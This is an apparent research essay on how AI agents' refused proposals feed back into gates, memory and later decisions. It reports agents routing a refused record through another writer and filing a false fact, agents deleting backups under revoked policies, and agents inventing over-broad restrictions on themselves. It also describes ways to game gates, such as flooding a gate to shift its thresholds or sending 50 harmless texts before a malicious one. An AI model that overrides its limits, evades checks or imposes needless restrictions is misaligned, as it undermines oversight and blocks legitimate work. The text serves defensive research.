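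Brown's trials with language models show that a refusal can leave every rule intact and still lead to a false fact in the database, an outcome outside the guarantee. Four Claude models each tried three times to file a set of records, with the gate's refusals as their only feedback. One record concerned a household in a district where the writer had no authority, so no edit to the record could make it acceptable. After the refusal, the model in one trial sent the record through a writer who did have authority. In three trials the model resubmitted the record with caveats, in two it dropped the record, and in five it tried to file it in a part of the store where the household did not belong. In the remaining trial, the model moved the household to the wrong district, and the gate accepted this false record because no rule specified where the household lived.

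A developer who also wants to keep refused proposals from affecting the agent itself would need to control writes to its memory. Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, specify an agent whose memory and learned policy each have their own procedure for committing, rejecting and undoing changes. They have tested some components but not the complete design.

### The argument from authority

Nobody authorised a refused proposal. If refusals could change the rules, anyone able to provoke a refusal could change them without authority. This holds whether or not the refusal was correct.

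Correct refusals can loosen a rule if the gate enforcing it adjusts its own threshold. Suppose a gate is set to refuse about 5% of requests because its operators want a steady workload for reviewers. An agent sends a batch of outrageous requests, and the gate correctly refuses them all. This pushes the refusal rate above 5%, so the gate raises the level of risk it will accept. It then allows the agent's next request, which it would have refused before the batch.

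Attackers could also exploit refusals that tighten a rule. If operators' refusals went into the shared table of catastrophic actions, an attacker who tricked one agent into making a forbidden request could disable that action for every other agent in the same situation.

Some attackers can issue refusals as well as provoke them. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' persistent memory, lets participants reject memory items and put them in dispute. According to one of its lemmas, a campaign of wrongful rejections alters no local memory store. Attackers can also hold at most f × r_max items in dispute at once, where f is the number of hostile identities and r_max is the number of open rejections each may have, so five identities with three rejections each could dispute 15 items. If a disputed item turns out to be sound, the rejection counts against whoever made it.

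The off-switch game's argument about evidence still holds, because a refusal can contain information about what people want. The argument from authority concerns who may act on that information. Under that argument, an administrator may read the log, find that a rule causes false blocks and amend it, but the amendment is a separate decision made by the administrator.

If refused proposals can't change the rules and nobody reads the log, a gate with a bad rule will go on making the same false blocks indefinitely. *Authority at Commit Time* acknowledges that an incomplete or badly written rule can reject valid work, and calls for monitored appeals and independent rule-writers. How well this separation protects the rules without preserving their errors depends on how quickly people handle appeals.

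### The argument from replay

Keeping refusals from affecting later verdicts makes decisions easier to audit, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the gate. An auditor who runs the same request against the same rules and facts should get the same verdict, whatever the gate refused beforehand. Otherwise, the auditor cannot tell whether a different verdict is an error or the result of earlier refusals.

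Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, found this problem in their own system, CASCADE, which checks text for hidden malicious instructions before it reaches an AI system's tools. CASCADE allows the text, refers it to a person or denies it. According to its documentation, it denies text whose risk score reaches a fixed threshold.

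They ran it on 5,000 texts. That threshold produced 24 denials, all among the first 48 texts. Because the collection contained 1,120 groups of identical texts, they could check whether the same input always got the same verdict. The verdicts differed in 13 groups, and in each of these the one that differed was among the first 48. The system denied twelve malicious texts early in the run but referred them when they came up again. It passed one harmless text the first time and sent it to a person the next.

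The cause was a calibration component that supplied the thresholds. It supplied different values during a warm-up period, which by default lasted until it had observed at least 50 requests. Refused requests counted towards the 50 like any others, so the gate was not learning from what it had blocked. But without the refused request, the warm-up would have ended one request later, and a different text might have been judged against the early thresholds. The refusal was therefore not inert by the comparison of two histories.

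Someone who knew about the warm-up could send 50 harmless texts before a malicious one and expect the malicious one to be referred when it might otherwise have been denied. The damage in this run was small, since a person would still have seen the twelve texts.

The log did not show which thresholds were intended. CASCADE had recorded one component of each text's score, but not the combined score it used to decide or the thresholds for each request. The released code contained four candidates for the threshold that triggers a referral. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş identified the right one, 0.36, because the software moved certain scores to exactly 0.05 or 0.02 below the threshold, and 158 texts had a score of 0.31 and 88 had a score of 0.34. They could not recover the threshold for denials.

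According to McCann, a gate is replayable only if its verdict is a fixed function of the policy, the intent and a recorded context. If the context includes the results of earlier actions, such as an account balance, the log must store those results or allow someone to reconstruct them.

A gate can meet this condition even if past refusals affect its later verdicts. For example, if the recorded context includes the number of earlier denials, an auditor can still reproduce every verdict exactly. The replay argument therefore rules out hidden dependence on past refusals, but not dependence that the log records.

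### Counters that are meant to tighten access

Many systems are designed so that past refusals affect later decisions. A bank card stops working after several wrong PINs because each wrong guess makes it more likely that a thief has the card, and more guesses would give the thief more chances to find the right PIN.

The second reason applies to any gate that makes mistakes. Suppose a gate wrongly allows 1% of forbidden requests, and its errors on different wordings are independent. An agent that tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of getting one through. If the gate locks the agent out after five denials, the chance falls to about 5%. Counting denials adds no protection when the gate makes no such mistakes. In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payments by AI agents, models at the highest level often tried again after a refusal. They made 9,385 payment calls in 4,960 test runs, and the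 gate denied every one.

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a counter that rises by 1 with every authenticated request, including those the gate then denies. The gate accepts a request only if the new count is below a limit and some rule permits the request. With a limit of 10, an agent that makes nine forbidden requests will have its tenth denied, even if a rule permits it. The count resets when the time window ends. Because allowed and denied requests count equally, the counter limits total activity rather than refusals in particular.

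*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) counts earlier denials against later requests. It gives each request a risk score, approves scores up to 39, sends higher ones for review and denies the highest. In one test, three denials added 15 points to the scores of later requests. The score for a weather query rose from 0 to 15 and the score for a user-profile request rose from 15 to 30, so the system still approved both. The extra points are meant to turn reviews into denials only for borderline requests, with scores of about 55 to 69.

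The paper reports a false-denial rate of zero for safe tools after an attack. That figure does not cover cases where the earlier denials were mistakes. In those cases, an agent with a legitimate borderline request would lose access to the human reviewer, the person most likely to notice the error. Agents also repeat requests for innocent reasons, as the package installers in the coding experiments did, and a counter that treats every repeat as suspicious would penalise those agents.

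Lockout counters are compatible with the argument from authority under certain conditions. Someone with authority has to write the counting rule in advance, so that refusals change the count but not the rule. The count should only tighten access, so that an attacker who provokes refusals can cause a nuisance but cannot gain permissions. It should also apply only to the agent that made the requests, expire after a time and exclude failures of the gate. Even with these limits, an attacker who controls what an agent reads may be able to lock that agent out of its work.

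### Rejections that a later process uses

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) is a format for recording an AI system's reasoning. It requires a record and a verdict before anything may enter lasting memory or clear a plan. It also logs refusals so that other programs can learn from them.

In Chang and Chang's example, a text about music lessons contains three claims. The system accepts the claim that two things occur together in the data. It defers the claim that one causes the other and notes which evidence is missing, so it can reconsider if a suitable study appears. It rejects the policy recommendation and suggests how to repair it. The log keeps both the rejection and the suggested repair, and a later process uses them to calculate the losses from past decisions. Chang and Chang also name a system that uses recorded verdicts to revise policies.

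This goes against strict inertness, since a refusal can eventually change how the system behaves. But a rejected claim changes nothing at the time the system records it. Each record also includes the policy version used to reach the verdict, so a reader can tell which decisions came before a revision. Chang and Chang use the example as an illustration and leave experiments to future work, so there is no evidence yet that learning from these rejections improves later decisions.

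The delay gives people time to review the refusals, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. If the later process revises rules automatically, an attacker who can fill the log with refusals slowly regains the influence that the separation was meant to remove. A developer could prevent this by treating each revision as a proposal that must pass its own gate and get approval from someone with authority over the rules. Quipu's approval requests already work this way for individual writes.

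## Past refusals read back as precedents and lessons

Logged refusals can influence a gate even if they never change its rules. If the approver is a language model, its software may show it similar past cases and their recorded decisions to help it decide a request. An agent can also keep notes on what a gate refused and read them before its next task. Either way, the refusal affects later tasks through stored memory, without any change to weights or rules.

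One reason to allow this is consistency. Two customers with the same complaint should get the same answer, and written rules rarely settle every case.

The main argument against reusing past refusals is that a false block, which would otherwise stop one action, can also stop similar actions once software stores it and shows it to a model. If the model draws too broad a lesson, the block can also stop actions that have little in common with the original.

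### The recorded decision and the facts of the case

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, changed either the facts or the decisions in past cases while holding the other fixed. In one example, a customer asks the game shop Steam to refund a game she has played for 3 hours, after an update removed its co-op mode. The policy guarantees refunds only below 2 hours of play and leaves other requests to the reviewer's discretion. The reviewer, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, saw three past requests that were nearly identical but had weaker claims, such as a purchase made 200 days earlier. It approved the new request in none of six tries when all three past requests were marked "deny", and in six of six when they were marked "approve".

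They repeated this with 65 requests under paraphrases of nine public policies. All were close calls, meaning DeepSeek had approved each request in one to three of four tries without past cases. Each request had two sets of three near-copies, one set with facts that called for approval and the other with facts that called for denial. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request. Without past cases, it approved 55.1% of the time.

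| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past cases deserved approval | Past cases deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The effect of the recorded decision is the gap between the "approve" and "deny" rows, averaged over both columns: (38.5 + 44.9) / 2 = 41.7 percentage points. The effect of the facts is the gap between the columns when the model is given no decisions, which is −26.2 points, calculated from unrounded figures. So past cases that deserved approval made the model less likely to approve the new one.

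Two other models, and a second set of 34 requests under the policies of six invented organisations, gave results in the same directions:

| Effect on approval, in points | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded decision, public policies | +41.7 | +32.7 | not tested |
| Recorded decision, invented policies | +53.7 | +31.2 | +30.9 |
| Facts, public policies | −26.2 | −21.0 | not tested |
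| Facts, invented policies | −27.9 to −32.4 | not tested | not tested |

The range in the last row covers three ways of placing the past cases in the conversation. All the 95% intervals exclude zero. The requests were close calls for DeepSeek, though not necessarily for the other two models.

The effect of the facts may come from comparison. A customer who played for 3 hours looks worse next to three who played for under 2. If the comparison showed the model real weaknesses in requests, approvals should fall mainly on requests that people would deny. Human annotators judged 39 of the requests, and approvals fell by 24.6 points on those they would approve and 23.3 points on those they would deny. The groups are small, but the comparison evidently moves some decisions away from the right answer.

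In the bottom row of the first table, correct refusals (right) lowered approval from 55.1% to 28.7%. False blocks (left) lowered it to 5.6%, because the recorded denial and the strong facts pushed in the same direction. Mistaken refusals in a stored record therefore affect the model more than correct ones do.

Hiding the decisions does not fully solve this. In a later run, Yao and colleagues compared retrieving past cases without their decisions to retrieving nothing. Cases that deserved denial made no detectable difference, but cases that deserved approval lowered the approval rate by 22.3 points. A false block could therefore make similar requests less likely to be approved even if the record omitted the decision.

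The effect of the recorded decision depends on how closely the past cases resemble the current request. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect fell from 42.7 points to 9.0, with an interval that reaches zero, while the effect of the facts was still −22.3. The danger is therefore mostly in borderline cases that resemble earlier ones. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect of the recorded decision from 55.1 to 37.5 points on the invented policies.

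Chance can also turn close calls into lasting refusals. A request with a 55% chance of approval has a 9% chance of being denied three times in a row. If the software then retrieves those denials for every similar request, the system could keep refusing such requests. This is an inference, because Yao and colleagues did not test a stream of requests in which a model's own decisions become its later precedents.

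Correct precedents can also help. On 24 cases that required one step of arithmetic, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without past cases, 93.8% with correctly decided past cases and 81.2% when the experimenters had reversed the decisions. The interval for the difference between correct and reversed decisions includes zero, so the benefit is uncertain.

### Deciding the old cases again

As a possible safeguard, a model can decide each retrieved case again from its facts, and the new verdict is shown in place of the stored one. Yao and colleagues tested this on the invented policies after reversing a quarter of the stored decisions. With no check, the wrong decisions moved DeepSeek's verdicts 18.3 points in the direction of those decisions. The shift was 40.2 points when the reversed decisions were for the cases the search ranked highest. With re-decided cases, it was between −2.0 and 9.8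 points, depending on the checking model and procedure.

But the checking models made errors of their own. Yao and colleagues had chosen in advance a measure that includes those errors. On that measure, the check removed an estimated 31% to 50% of the shift, short of their 70% goal, and the intervals included zero. The store also gave DeepSeek an advantage as a checker, because DeepSeek had confirmed many of the original decisions.

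### Revoked records that still reach the agent

A person who finds a false block could instead mark its record as no longer in force. Many agent-memory systems keep a revoked record so that people can inspect its history. Whether the mark helps depends on what the software does with it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) studied this in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* by loading five agent-memory systems with an old policy that permitted a harmful action and a replacement that forbade it.

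Two systems returned the old policy to the application marked as expired, Graphiti by default and mem0 after the experimenters switched off its filter for expired records. In every scenario, both ranked the revoked policy above its replacement, probably because revoked policies tended to use more absolute wording. The experimenters then ran nine models through nine scenarios ten times on each system, and the models took the harmful action in 43.1% of trials.

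In the four scenarios where the agent's instructions contained no rule against the action, the rate was 81.0%. One of these used a stored command to grant access instead of a policy, and excluding that scenario, the rate was 86.7%. In the five scenarios where the instructions forbade the action, the rate was 12.9%.

A scenario about deleting backups accounts for most of that second figure. The old policy called for deleting all backups if anyone suspected a breach, and agents deleted them in 83 of 180 trials. The other four scenarios produced only 33 harmful actions in 720 trials, or 4.6%. The rule against deleting backups was the only one with an exception, for deletions that the chief information security officer had approved in writing, and the old backup policy was the only one that claimed precedence over other rules. Shen and colleagues cannot tell which of these features mattered.

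The difference between 81.0% and 12.9% does not measure how much a rule in the instructions helps, because the two groups contain different scenarios. Models tend to refuse some of the forbidden actions, such as deleting audit logs, even without a rule.

The agents never saw the revocation mark because the application passed them only the text of each record, so the two policies appeared to have equal standing. Telling the agents to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%, since they could not tell which facts were outdated. A filter that withheld marked records lowered the rate to zero in 1,620 trials.

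A mark showing that a refusal was overturned will therefore work only if the software checks it at every retrieval. Shen and colleagues tested only revoked permissions, where missing the mark can make an agent too permissive. An agent that misses the mark on an overturned refusal would probably be too cautious instead.

Even the filter fails once an agent has saved a conclusion it drew from a revoked record. In another experiment on Graphiti, agents that had taken the harmful action saved their decision, and new agents then worked on related tasks with the filter on. When the experimenters stored the decision directly, it counted as a current record, and the new agents took the harmful action in 72% to 83% of runs. When the decision went through Graphiti's usual process for adding memories, which discarded most of these notes, the rate was 8% to 13%. Overturning a refusal may therefore also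 require finding the notes that agents derived from it.

### Lessons broader than the refusal

An agent can also save a wrong lesson from a refusal. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models act as personal assistants in 60-day simulations. Each day began with a new conversation, but the models could carry notes forward. On Day 19, Qwen 3.8 Max tried to deal with a rent review due by Day 26. The software rejected the attempt because the evidence did not match the procedure.

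Qwen guessed that a record was missing. It first wrote a note calling the records "likely incomplete", but the note was too long to save. It then saved a shorter version that omitted "likely" and included an instruction to retry once a companion record had arrived. On Day 24 it reported that it had not retried because none had arrived, though the rejection had never required a companion record.

The same model did well when the condition for trying again was clear. In the same run, it reached a daily quota on another matter, waited for the reset and tried again the next day. Elsewhere in the benchmark, some responses named the field the model had to correct and the source it had to use. In all 99 of these cases where enough time remained, a second request was accepted, and 91 reached the intended outcome. After a vague refusal, the agent has to guess the condition for trying again, and if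 it saves that guess in a note, it can later mistake it for fact.

Zhang and colleagues classified 1,936 failures and found that the main problem in 18.9% of them was a restriction the model had imposed on itself. The share ranged from 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which ran in a different setup, to 29.8% for Qwen. Some of these restrictions did not begin with a refusal, as when some models treated a ban on making commitments as a ban on asking questions.

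Correcting a false note can undo its effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3-Max a note that wrongly forbade it to contact anyone. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials with the original note, in 8 of 60 when the note was reworded without changing its meaning, and in all 60 when the note was corrected. In 360 control trials where contact really was forbidden, the model never attempted it. The researchers wrote the false note themselves, so the experiment does not show how easily a model would give up a restriction it had made itself.

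*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader mistake in a set of text games whose rules players have to discover. In one, GemForge, players combine ingredients and gems to make more valuable gems. One agent used the model Claude Opus 5 and EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each game. The agent tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag. By the fifth game, its instructions forbade all fusions of second-tier and third-tier gems, including combinations it had never tried. At least one of the forbidden combinations would have worked.

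The game carried out the failed fusion and showed the result, so the failure was not a block. The agent's mistake is easier to correct than a similar mistake about a gate, because one successful fusion would show that the ban was wrong. An agent that misreads a refusal never finds out what the action would have done. It can discover its mistake only by asking again, which it has learned to avoid.

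Keeping the original record might help, because the agent could later see how little evidence it had. Li and colleagues compared methods that distil experience into rules or lessons with one that puts complete histories of earlier games in the prompt. With the model Kimi K3, complete histories produced the highest peak score, 63.3, compared with 62.4 for EvoTest, one of the distilling methods, and much more improvement from early to late games. But with Claude Opus 5, EvoTest reached 66.1 and complete histories 60.9. The results therefore do not show that raw records are better in general. Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the interactions behind it, so that an agent can revise the rule when it gets new feedback.

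### Checking a rule before it takes effect

A developer can allow refusals to produce lasting rules but test each rule first. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that works this way. A language model converts each proposed action into a record with fixed fields, such as the data, the recipient and the purpose. Each rule pairs a condition on these fields with a decision to allow or refuse. When feedback reveals mistakes, another call to a language model proposes changes to the rules, such as splitting a broad rule into narrower ones.

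A program then checks that the new set of rules is valid and contains no conflicts. Suppose one rule forbids sending confidential data outside the company, and the model proposes another that allows sending any data for an audit. Both would apply to a confidential file sent to an outside auditor, with opposite results, so the program rejects the proposal. The system also counts the earlier correct decisions a change would reverse and weighs them against the mistakes the change would fix.

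A rule that passes takes effect only once enough evidence supports it, and it loses effect if later feedback contradicts it. Nguyen and colleagues report that, on three benchmarks of agent safety and security, their method made more accurate decisions than gates in which a language model applies the policy, including some that learn by storing safety lessons as text. The advantage persisted when some of the feedback was wrong. These comparisons cover only the actions to which an active rule applied. A mistake in filling in the fields can still lead to a wrong decision.

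Of these checks, only the demand for more evidence could stop the gem ban, which makes it the most important check against over-generalising. As a rule for a gate, the ban could be valid and free of conflicts. It would not reverse any earlier correct decision about untried combinations, because there would be none.

Meeting that demand requires feedback from outside the gate. VEPA learns from actions labeled with the correct decision. If a developer used the gate's own verdicts as those labels, every refusal would count as evidence for the rule that caused it, and a bad rule would seem better supported each time it blocked an action.

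### Rules written from failed tasks

Producing a good rule is difficult even when an agent has a full record of what went wrong. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, tested this with two small, 7-billion-parameter language models playing text games. Rules that people wrote and assigned to each type of game raised the models' success rate from 15.6% to 20.6%, so the models could follow useful advice.

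Rules that a model wrote from failed games did not reliably beat the original instructions. Rules written from step-by-step records of each game scored 3.75 points higher than rules written from short summaries, but 1.88 points lower than the original instructions. Rules written by comparing two different actions from the same point in a game scored 1.25 points lower. GEPA, an established search method that rewrites and selects instructions over many rounds, scored 1.25 points higher, but the interval for the difference includes zero, and one of the two models did worse with it.

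Ray and Goyal examined 32 of the learned rules. Seven were usable strategies based on what had happened, nine were plausible but too general to help, and sixteen were wrong, malformed or shortcuts. Even a clear comparison between two actions does not show when the better one will be right again, and the model often copied a detail of one game or drew a broader lesson than the evidence supported.

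VEPA's better results may be partly due to its feedback, which identifies the action the gate misjudged. The game-playing agents mostly learned from whole games in which any move might have caused the failure. A refusal also identifies the exact action, so an agent has less to work out than it would from a whole game, but it does not establish that the action was wrong. Neither experiment trained on refusals, and results from small models in text games may not carry over to stronger models.

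### How much evidence, and for how long

An evidence threshold can prevent the leap from one case to a general ban. Suppose reviewers examine n randomly chosen refusals under a proposed rule and find that all n were correct. With 95% confidence, the rule's share of false blocks could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For a single refusal this is 95%, so one correct block is almost no evidence about the rule. It falls to 26% after 10 refusals, 9.5% after 30, and just under 5% after 59. The refusals also have to be spread across everything the rule would forbid, because ten failures to fuse jade with opal would be evidence only about jade and opal.

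Waiting for this much evidence does little harm if the gate already stops each bad proposal, because the threshold delays only the lasting rule. If the gate misses some, waiting does more harm, and people may reasonably write a rule after a single serious case, relying on their understanding of the danger, which the number of refusals doesn't reflect.

Review can remove false blocks that a threshold would have counted as evidence. Reviewers who cannot read every refusal could start with those the software retrieves most often, because in the experiment with reversed decisions, errors in the highest-ranked cases did more than twice as much damage as random ones. If each saved note recorded which refusal it came from, the software could remove the note when reviewers overturn the refusal.

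A developer who lets saved refusals expire has to choose a period that suits the task. A 30-day limit on Qwen's note would not have helped with a rent review due in seven days, because the note would still have been in effect at the deadline. A better rule would have been to ask again before the deadline, regardless of the note. A second attempt on Day 25 would have used one request, and the software would still have checked it.
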